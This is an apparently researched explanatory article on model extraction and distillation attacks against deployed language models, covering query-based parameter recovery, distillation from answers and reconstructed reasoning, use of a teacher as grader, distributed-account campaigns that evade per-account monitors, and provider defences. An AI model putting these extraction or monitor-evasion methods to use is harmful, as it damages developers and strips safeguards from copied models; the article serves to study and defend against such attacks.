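# How adversaries learn from deployed AI models by querying them, and how developers defend against it

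## How outsiders learn about a model they can only query

Probing an AI model means querying it to learn what it can do, where it fails and how its safeguards react. Most companies that sell AI keep their models on their own servers and answer queries from anyone who opens an account, so a competitor or a foreign agency can often probe a model without breaking in. A competitor can also use large numbers of answers to train its own model. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this in a February 2026 memorandum to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Developers defend themselves by restricting access, watching for suspicious traffic, altering what their models return, hiding marks in the output and enforcing their terms of service.

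### What a deployed model gives back

A deployed model is one that its developer has made available for other people to use. Some developers publish the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model and run it. Others keep the parameters private and sell access through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for one program to send requests to another and receive replies.

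A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The reply to a query contains more than the resulting text. The sample reply in Anthropic's documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* also includes counts of the input and output tokens and the reason the model stopped, such as finishing its answer, reaching a length limit or declining to respond. Some services also return the token probabilities. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that these probabilities were widely available early on, until many providers restricted them for fear of extraction.

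Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text in which the model works on the problem before giving its final answer. Providers differ in how much of it they show. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and the caller gets either a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models such as GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the hidden reasoning tokens. Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. DeepSeek's API, by contrast, returns the reasoning next to the final answer, as *Thinking Mode* explains. In older documentation, DeepSeek told users that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, though that older service rejected any request for token probabilities.

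Providers usually combine several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Separate classifiers, which are models that only label text as permitted or forbidden, screen the model's inputs or outputs. Providers can also ban accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

Outsiders can also learn from refusals. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the reply normally names the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The label "cyber" marks a request that could enable attacks on computers, "frontier_llm" one that could help somebody develop a competing model, and "reasoning_extraction" an attempt to make the model print its internal reasoning. Harmless work also triggers the classifiers, so honest programmers need the labels to know what to change, but anyone mapping the safeguards receives them too.

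### A model small enough to solve

Every answer is therefore an observation of the model that produced it. A model with only three parameters makes it easiest to see how much one observation can reveal.

A logistic model takes a few numbers that describe a case and returns the probability that the answer to some question is yes, for example that an email is spam. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

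z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The second step is reversible, so anyone who sees p can compute z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives a linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | z | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
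| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −2 |

The outsider now has the whole model and can calculate its output for any input without querying it again. At (2, 1), for instance, z is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Rounding the outputs to three decimals barely protects the model, since the recovered weights are then 0.9997 and −2.002 instead of 1 and −2.

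The same argument works for any number of inputs. A logistic model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries recover them, provided that each query adds information the others don't. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this to attack commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) credits them with first presenting the concept of model extraction, the use of a model's answers to reproduce its parameters, behaviour or abilities. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all ran prediction models for customers and returned high-precision probabilities with their answers. The researchers trained logistic models on public data sets as stand-ins for proprietary ones and extracted copies that agreed with the originals on every input tested, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's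 prices, the bill would have been under ten cents. They also attacked live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts, and extracted a digit-recognition model from Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

If the service returns only yes or no, with yes meaning a probability above one half, each reply carries at most one bit, so three replies can distinguish at most eight cases. In the example, a yes at (1, 0) and a no at (0, 1) fit infinitely many pairs of weights. The outsider instead has to search for the boundary between yes and no by taking one input that the model accepts and one that it rejects, querying the point halfway between them, and keeping the half in which the answer flips. Ten such queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original width. Even a perfect map of the boundary doesn't show how confident the model is on either side of it, which is the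 only difference between a model with weights of 10 and −20 and one with weights of 1 and −2.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when a model returns labels without probabilities. Extraction took about 2,050 queries on average with a boundary search that Lowd and Meek had devised earlier, fifty times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Another method needed only 827 queries and reached over 99% agreement with the model. It trains a copy on the answers received so far, sends the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the replies. Withholding probabilities increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent extraction, at least for models this simple.

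### From solving to imitating

Attackers can't solve exactly for the parameters of a model with layers. Tramèr and colleagues tried to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Because its equations are non-linear, they had a computer gradually adjust a copy until its outputs fitted the network's answers. This method can settle on parameters that fit well but are wrong. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases with one query per unknown parameter, and on 99.96% with five.

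This method does not extend to large language models. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, so at five queries per parameter, an outsider would have to send 350 billion queries. A text-only service also returns only words sampled from the model's probabilities, so the outsider has no numbers to put into equations. The outsider can instead train another model on those words.

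Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, and developers ordinarily use it innocently, to compress a large model into a smaller and cheaper one. For language models, whoever trains the student collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs, which means continuing the training of an existing model on these new examples. The student learns more from richer outputs. As Libon and colleagues explain, a full set of token probabilities shows how the teacher ranked the alternatives, and a reasoning trace shows how to break down a problem, while a bare answer shows only the result.

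*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a student's capability, meaning its success on the same tasks as the teacher, from its fidelity, meaning how similar its responses are to the teacher's. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as student, and allowed each extraction method 1,000 queries. One method trained the student on the teacher's complete answers, another on answers stripped down to the solution. The two resulting students scored almost the same on six standard tests, 61.10% and 61.05%, but their fidelity was 0.337 and 0.073 respectively, on a scale where unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones 1. The student model was already capable before the experiment, so the test scores don't show how much it learned from the teacher. Still, the fidelity scores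 show that a student can keep its abilities while sounding quite unlike its teacher, so a copy may not be recognisable by the way it answers.

Liu and colleagues divide extraction into four stages: acquiring the queries, sending them to the teacher, training the student, and evaluating it. The provider and the outsider interact only in the second stage, when the provider sees the queries and decides what to send back. Afterwards the outsider can filter, reword or discard the answers unobserved, and the provider gets another chance to act only if it can obtain and examine the finished student.

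### What an outsider has to work with

Outsiders with the same aim can have very different chances of achieving it. Libon and colleagues describe an outsider's means with three quantities, (Q, D, P).

Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the outsider can make to the model. It is limited by the outsider's money, and by the provider's quotas and monitoring insofar as the outsider cannot get around them. Even refused queries can cost money. Anthropic charges for refusals in three categories, including the two that concern competing models and internal reasoning, to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. More queries do not always produce a better copy. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget to 10,000 queries, fidelity fell sharply for two of the four methods they compared.

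D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the outsider has available to send. Libon and colleagues found that earlier evaluations generally confused it with Q, the number of calls, by assuming that the outsider sends each prompt exactly once. Each extra call costs a fee, while each extra good prompt, one that draws out the skill the outsider is after, takes work to write or find. An outsider with 4,000 calls and 1,000 prompts can send each prompt four times and keep the best answer, but with 10,000 prompts they have to choose which ones to send.

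P is the interface profile, which covers what the service lets users send, what it does to answers before returning them, and what it returns. A service may accept only a prompt, or it may also let callers adjust how randomly the model picks its words, carry on a conversation over several turns, or write the opening words of the model's answer. Before returning an answer, the provider may filter it, cut it short or replace the reasoning trace with a summary. The output can include text, token probabilities and the calls that the model makes to other software. Libon and colleagues disregard the provider's motives. A summary of the reasoning has the same effect on the outsider whether it is meant to save time, hinder copying or both. The profile also changes whenever a provider revises its API, so a defence that worked last year may now face opponents with different access to the model. In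 Libon and colleagues' experiment, one additional input option removed most of the protection that a published defence had seemed to give.

Computation on the outsider's own machines does not count against any of the three. This is a simplification, since training a student model costs money, but it is sensible for judging defences because the provider cannot control that computation.

(Q, D, P) does not specify what the outsider wants to learn. Often the outsider wants the model's answers as training data for distilling a student. Queries can also expose the target's own training data. After 41,216 queries to a face-recognition model, Tramèr and colleagues had a copy good enough to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the target's training set. Other outsiders look for kinds of input on which the model fails. They may look in particular for shortcuts, which are surface cues that a model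 relies on instead of the property its makers meant it to detect. For example, a fraud detector might react to the layout of an invoice and ignore the sums. Someone who has learned how a spam filter or malware detector decides can look for inputs that it will let through, a motive that Tramèr and colleagues listed in 2016. Outsiders can also use repeated queries to learn about the safeguards: which requests set off a classifier, how soon a ban follows, and whether a protection that looks sound to its owner is a fake defence, meaning one that fails against a determined opponent.

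## How probing differs from ordinary misuse

Probing is querying a system for what its answers reveal about the system itself, while ordinary misuse is using the answers to do harm. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing message, an email that tricks its reader into giving up a password, wants the message and could get it just as well from another model or a hired writer. Someone who probes a model is interested in that particular model. Even when the aim is to train a rival model, each answer is useful mainly as an example of what the probed model does.

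Developers often call probing misuse too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside fraud, surveillance and weapons development. This grouping makes sense for a company that has to stop all seven, but methods that detect fraud can easily miss distillation.

### Clear cases of misuse

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how several government-backed groups used the company's Gemini models in late 2025. APT42, an Iranian group, had Gemini look up official email addresses at particular organisations and research possible business partners to find a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, used Gemini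 to collect information about cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. These groups used Gemini as a quick way to learn about people and companies.

Google's researchers also found malware, which they named HONESTCUE, that calls Gemini while it runs. The malware sends a fixed prompt to Gemini's API, receives the source code of a small program, and uses that program to download and start a second piece of malware. Google has not linked HONESTCUE to any known group and suspects a single developer or small team with modest skills, so it is not an example of state activity. The prompt asks for a program that fetches a file and runs it, as much legitimate software does, and Google accepts that the prompt is not malicious in itself. A harmless-looking prompt therefore doesn't show that the sender is probing. The only thing HONESTCUE's developer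 learned about Gemini that mattered to the attack was that it would write the code.

### Reconnaissance with an AI and reconnaissance of an AI

Security researchers use the word "reconnaissance" for the information-gathering that comes before an attack. In reconnaissance of an AI, the target is the model itself. APT42 instead used an AI to gather information about other targets, and so did an operator that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with Russian state espionage. GTG-20006 used AI to identify its targets' email and remote-access systems and to build lists of people to phish. It also scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

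An operation can misuse one system while probing another. GTG-20006 also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until they no longer did. The operator was misusing Claude, Anthropic's model, while probing the security products. People who misuse a model may also probe that model. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards.

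Probing is much older than AI. During the Cold War, the US Air Force needed to know where Soviet radars were and what they could do, because its bombers would have to avoid or jam them in a nuclear war. It sent aircraft known as ferrets along the Soviet border to record radar signals. They could only record radars that were switched on, so the crews often flew provocatively to get a reaction. According to The Space Review's *Robotic ravens*, they sometimes headed straight for the border and turned away at the last minute, or flew with other aircraft as if preparing for hostile action. These flights served as queries, and the radar signals were the answers. The Soviet Union gathered the same kind of information. Time's *Nikita & the RB-47* describes its weekly flights past the coast of Japan, which were so regular that they were known as the "Tokyo Express".

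A company that sells access to a model can't refuse to answer people who are probing it unless it can tell them from its customers. Soviet radar operators had more freedom to avoid being probed. When the United States began using satellites to collect radar signals, the operators knew when each large satellite would pass and could switch off their radars until it had gone. An aircraft that might be a bomber was harder to ignore, but the company is in a worse position still, because its business is answering strangers.

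### Six points of comparison

| | Misuse | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | An answer to use against somebody | Knowledge of the model, or examples of its behaviour |
| Is one query harmful by itself? | It can be, since one phishing message may be enough | Rarely, since one answer usually reveals little |
| Where can the provider detect it? | Often in one conversation or account | Usually only in many queries together, often across accounts |
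| Does a ban undo the gain? | Partly, by cutting off further help | No, the user keeps every answer already collected |
| Who is harmed, and when? | Outsiders, often soon afterwards | The developer first, and others later if at all |
| Which response fits? | Refusing, banning, warning the targets | Revealing less in each answer, linking accounts, altering answers |

The most important practical difference is how much traffic a provider must examine to detect the activity. A provider can often recognise a request for a phishing kit from the request alone. Extraction is seldom visible in a single request, so the detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) classifies 1,500 queries at a time. Even examining all of an account's queries may not be enough. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated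 distillation campaigns into records of real chatbot use. Each campaign was spread over 50 accounts, none of which sent more queries than a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected at most 1% of the campaigns. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts whose queries were unusual when taken together detected 86% to 100% of the campaigns built from a set of maths problems, when tested on weeks of data not used to design them. The campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the traffic in these tests, far more than they would on a large commercial service, so the tests are better evidence that group monitoring outperforms single-account monitoring than that it would achieve the same detection rate on such a service.

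Banning an account does more to stop ordinary misuse than to stop probing. A ban can't recall a phishing message, but it can stop misuse that depends on continued access. HONESTCUE, for example, needs a fresh answer from Gemini whenever it runs, so it stops working as designed once Google cuts off its access. Somebody who has been collecting answers keeps them after a ban. In Khilar's experiment, the group monitors typically raised their first alarm at the end of the first week, after about 1,640 queries. By then the campaign had enough material to raise a small model's score on a school maths test by an estimated 8.8 percentage points, from 3.5%. Continuing to 3,000 queries would have increased the gain to 10.4 points, so a provider that banned every account at the first alarm would have left the campaign with more than four-fifths of that gain. The simulated answers came from existing data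 sets, not a live model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Bans also tend not to keep adversaries out for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to a model through accounts they control and replace each banned account with a new one.

Misuse can harm its victims quickly. An unidentified group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had looked for. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction does not usually put ordinary users at risk, and that the danger is to developers and providers. Anthropic argues that extraction could endanger the public later, because a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards and could help people with weapons or cyberattacks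 when Claude would refuse. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model trained on answers to maths and coding questions gets no examples of refusals.

Refusal works well against misuse because the answer itself causes the harm. When the China-based group UNC795 asked Gemini for abilities that broke Google's rules, Gemini did not comply. But refusing a prober's harmless questions would mean refusing the same questions from everyone else. In a 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI instead advise AI companies to watch for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, share information with other providers, and subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation.

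### Hard cases

A provider can receive the same text from a customer who is probing its model and from one who is not. Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt that it saw distillers use repeatedly. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with the reasoning set out in full. A retailer might send a thousand variations of this prompt to get commentary on the sales figures of each of its thousand shops. A developer might send the same thousand variations to collect worked examples for training a model, which would be probing.

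Khilar gives a short proof that a better monitor would not solve this problem. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some group of honest customers sends exactly the kind of traffic that a campaign would send. A monitor that catches a campaign with probability β must also raise an alarm with probability β in those honest weeks, because the traffic is the same. Its rate of false alarms is then at least π × β. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, it follows that

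β ≤ α / π

If honest users' queries look like a campaign in one week out of ten, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in only one week out of a hundred, it can catch a campaign in at most one week out of ten. This limit applies to monitors that use only the queries. Anthropic also had network addresses and request metadata, which it says let it attribute campaigns to particular companies.

Researchers run academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on commercial models to learn how good the models are. This counts as probing, since the term doesn't imply wrongdoing, but it complicates detection. In Khilar's simulations, honest groups running a well-known school maths test from three or ten accounts set off one of the monitors in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The monitor was detecting groups of accounts that moved to an unusual topic together, whatever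 their reason.

People who test safeguards are probing the model, but their work can look like misuse because they have to send harmful requests to find out whether the model refuses them. Asking users who they are helps little, because attackers can lie. APT31, a China-based group, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool, and then had it analyse ways into specific American targets. Evidence that someone does real security research doesn't rule out crime either. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

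Outside observers have to guess who is behind a probing campaign. The cybersecurity company GreyNoise runs honeypots, servers set up to attract and record attacks, that imitate machines running AI models. From October 2025 to January 2026 it recorded a campaign that tried to make these servers connect to outside addresses, including 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. The campaign used a standard vulnerability research tool, and GreyNoise judged that security researchers or bounty hunters were "probably" behind it, though the scale and timing suggested that they were pushing the limits of what is acceptable. The campaign targeted the servers rather than the models' behaviour, but a model provider faces the same uncertainty when an unannounced tester appears in its logs.

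A government institute that evaluates a foreign model to advise its own citizens on whether to use it is also probing. A list of questions on which the model fails could go into a public warning, or to an agency that wants to exploit the failures. The institute's questions could be the same in both cases, so the definition counts both as probing, and any judgement about whether the evaluation was legitimate has to rest on what happened to the results. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the institute can run every test on its own computers, and the developer will have no record of it.

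The three US agencies accuse the Chinese company MiniMax of distilling several American models. In the same passage, they mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software development. An engineer who uses Claude Code just to fix a bug isn't probing the model, even if they work for a competitor. Nor is this misuse, unless the software does harm. It may still break Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. Counting everyday programming as distillation would overstate how much distillation takes place.

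The distinction can become less clear over time. If the engineers' employer saves their sessions and later trains a model on them, the company has much the same material as a distiller, although nobody wrote the prompts for that purpose.

Someone in China, where Claude is blocked, has to use a proxy service to get its help with an essay. This breaks the provider's rules, but the user learns nothing about the model that matters to anyone else. Lawfare reports that some of these resellers sell records of their customers' requests and answers to Chinese model makers, who use them for distillation. Those companies then learn from the model without querying it themselves, because ordinary users have sent the requests. The CIA considered a similar division of labour in 1964, when it looked at flying a fast spy plane across the Soviet Union to activate its radars while three satellites recorded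 the signals, but it never flew the mission.

The definition can handle this if it is applied to whoever collects the answers for what they reveal, rather than to whoever typed the question, but that does not solve the problem of detection. Khilar calculates that the accounts Anthropic found at one reseller each forwarded only about six customer requests a day. If that traffic is statistically the same as that of the customers behind it, the α / π limit is at its most severe, because honest users with similar traffic are present every week. Khilar did not simulate such a service, and one that mixed several people's conversations in one account might still be detectable.

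Starting on 28 December 2025, two network addresses sent GreyNoise's honeypots 80,469 sessions in eleven days, testing more than 73 model endpoints (the addresses at which a server offers particular models). The most common message was "hi", sent 32,716 times. The senders also asked how many states there are in the United States, sometimes adding "What model are you?" GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was looking for badly configured proxy servers that would give free access to commercial models. IT Brew (2026) reported that Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, saw the same question in his own records and similarly thought the senders wanted to find open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

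These scans look like probing because they are automated, repetitive and made of trivial questions, but they were mostly aimed at gaining access rather than learning about the models. Zenity Labs, which has recorded similar scans, separates messages that check whether a model is answering from those that try to identify it. The word "hi" checks for an answer, while the question about the states can do both because, as GreyNoise's Bob Rudis told IT Brew, models handle it differently. Identifying the model behind an address counts as probing under the definition, but it is a very limited form, done here to help steal computing time.

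### Intent, pattern or authorisation

Intent is the best criterion for sorting these cases. It separates the retailer from the developer, excludes the engineer with a bug to fix, and includes the benchmark without implying wrongdoing. But a provider can't observe intent, and people lie about it, as APT31 did. Intent can also change after the exchange, or belong to someone other than the sender.

Anthropic says that a distillation attack differs from normal usage in its pattern, which providers can observe. The company looks for massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Semafor reports that OpenAI watches for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These patterns are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a definition based on them would misclassify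 Khilar's honest benchmark groups as distillers and the log-selling reseller as a collection of ordinary customers. It would also miss a tester who finds a serious weakness with one well-chosen question.

Rules on authorisation have the advantage of being written down. Google sells distillation as a service and forbids customers to distil Gemini without permission, so the same technique can be a product or a breach of contract. But developers write their own terms, and a developer could forbid all independent testing. Breaking the rules also doesn't make something probing, since the student with the essay breaks them and learns nothing of interest. Some probing needs nobody's permission. For example, the American electronic reconnaissance plane that a Soviet fighter shot down in July 1960 was on a course plotted to stay at least 75 miles from Soviet territory.

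Probing is therefore best defined by intent, with patterns as evidence of it and authorisation as a separate question about whether the developer has grounds to object. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* combines all three when it defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model. That definition works for a company deciding whom to act against, but it would be too narrow for probing in general because it leaves out everyone who studies a model without training another one. Since those people can produce the same traffic as a distiller, Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts against the accounts.

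## Collecting a model's answers to train a rival

A distillation campaign is an organised, large-scale effort to collect answers from another developer's model, without permission, as training data. The answers alone aren't enough to make a model. The model trained on them, called the student, has normally already been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. The student's developer adds the collected answers afterwards, during post-training, which teaches the model to reason at length, follow instructions and use tools.

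An adversary first needs prompts to send to the teacher model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data sets for this purpose contain around a million prompts, and that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part. The adversary can then ask the teacher for answers, reasoning, grades or new tasks, each of which helps the student model in a different way.

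### Answers and reasoning

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an improvement on this method, describes it as the dominant approach to models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose owners release only text. With N prompts xᵢ and teacher answers yᵢ, the developer minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

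where q(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would write the answer yᵢ itself. Because a model writes one token at a time, the logarithm for each answer is a sum over its tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69.

The formula makes the student more likely to write whatever the teacher wrote, so the student picks up the teacher's stock phrases along with its skill. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. The main benefit of training on a teacher's answers is a quick start in a field where the student is weak. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A competitor could gather some physics prompts, have a leading model answer them, and use the answers for a first round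 of training.

Rivals also want the teacher model's reasoning, but the large American companies withhold the raw trace, so rivals need a substitute. Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out in steps. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) mentions another method, which is to train a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers a service returns.

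A reconstruction may differ from the teacher's actual reasoning but can still be useful, because the student only needs steps that lead to a correct answer, and a developer can discard those that don't. Lambert believes that Chinese developers have obtained real reasoning tokens by circumventing the APIs' intended behaviour, because he thinks the data would otherwise be very hard to train on. He may be overstating the difficulty. When Allouah and colleagues trained students on the summaries that commercial services return, the students still gained some of the teacher's ability.

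### Grades and new tasks

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, a program can compare the student's answer with the known solution. Essays and plans have no such solution, so developers score them with another model, called a reward model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria.

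Suppose the student writes four answers to one prompt, and the teacher gives them 2, 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10. The average is 5. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training pushes the student towards the answers that scored 6 and 7 and away from the one that scored 2, with little effect from the one that scored 5. The student learns from the teacher's scores for its own answers, rather than from answers the teacher wrote. Those scores also cover mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and so could not have demonstrated how to avoid.

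Grading uses up queries quickly. If the student model generates eight answers to each prompt, 150,000 queries cover one round of grading for 18,750 prompts. The grades also soon go out of date because the student's answers change as it learns. Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude's grades in a live training run, given how widely DeepSeek had spread its access. He thinks it more likely that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or trying to get an internal model started. For example, a developer can train its own reward model on one batch of grades and then use that model as often as it likes.

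Campaigns also use the teacher to write new tasks. Anthropic says one goal of these campaigns is to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that reinforcement learning needs. A coding task might include a faulty program and tests that a correct repair will pass. The student tries to repair the program, and its score depends on whether the repair passes the tests. The teacher doesn't have to supply a solution, or even be able to find one, as long as the tests are sound, so the student can end up better at such tasks than the teacher.

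Copied answers are useful here too, because reinforcement learning can only build on successes that the student already has now and then. If the student solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^16 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%, and most of the computation goes to waste. If training on the teacher's solutions first raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 81%.

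Developers call this preliminary material cold-start data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, accepts that it helps but argues that it isn't necessary. The student can instead attempt each problem many times and train on its successful attempts, though this takes more computation. According to the essay, the usual bottleneck is building varied tasks that the student can't solve by cheating, and scoring them reliably. If that is right, a campaign that collects good tasks may gain more than one that collects only answers.

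### Anthropic's February 2026 report

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each company targeted Claude's agentic abilities, meaning its ability to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, or its reasoning and coding more generally, though the specific targets differed.

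| Company | Exchanges | Share | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Agentic coding; tool use and the coordination of tools |

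The shares are approximate because Anthropic gives only a minimum for each company. Anthropic's report describes DeepSeek first, though MiniMax sent about 87 times as many requests. Lambert attributes this order to DeepSeek's fame in the United States.

The company figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. If each account had lasted three months, that would be fewer than eight a day, which few providers would find suspicious. But usage varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

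The companies reached Claude through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Its accounts used both Anthropic's own API and cloud companies that resell Claude, so Anthropic could not cut the network off at any single point.

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and data attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, such data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot later took a narrower approach, trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans.

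Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch how MiniMax reacted to a new Claude release. Within 24 hours of the release, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. MiniMax evidently wanted the new model's answers immediately and could change which model it collected answers from without rebuilding the rest of its system. More than half the traffic still went to older models, so their answers presumably still had some use.

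*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many commentators responded by criticizing Anthropic's own data collection, and pointed to the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over downloaded books. That criticism is about fairness, not about whether the campaigns took place or how well they worked.

Anthropic later reported a campaign larger than these three combined. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

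### Why volume is a poor measure of value

An exchange can be as short as a one-word grade or as long as an extended programming session, and the examples that developers train on have become much longer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists three well-known data sets. Stanford Alpaca (2023) has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. Tülu 3 (2024) has about a million prompts and 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a set for teaching reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 tokens per prompt.

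In his first response to Anthropic's report, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

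Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as having a negligible effect, but that judgement depends on what the exchanges contained. At the length he assumes for the other two companies' exchanges, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, several times the size of the whole Tülu 3 dataset. If most were grades of about a hundred tokens each, the total would be nearer 15 million. Anthropic has published the categories of DeepSeek's requests but not how many fell into each.

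Even a count of tokens would not measure the quality of the answers. A campaign may discard every program that fails its tests, and a thousand well-made tasks with reliable tests could be more useful than a million answers to questions the student already handles well. Lambert also points out that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, so a developer has to experiment to learn how useful its collection is.

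### The reports from Google and OpenAI

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a smaller campaign with a narrower aim, involving over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts included an instruction to reason in the same language as the question. Google concluded from this instruction and the wide range of questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces, but it doesn't say how many prompts Gemini had answered by then or what the answers contained.

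This campaign was smaller than DeepSeek's, but it could have been valuable to someone whose model reasoned well in English and poorly in, say, Korean. Worked examples of reasoning are harder to find in most languages than in English.

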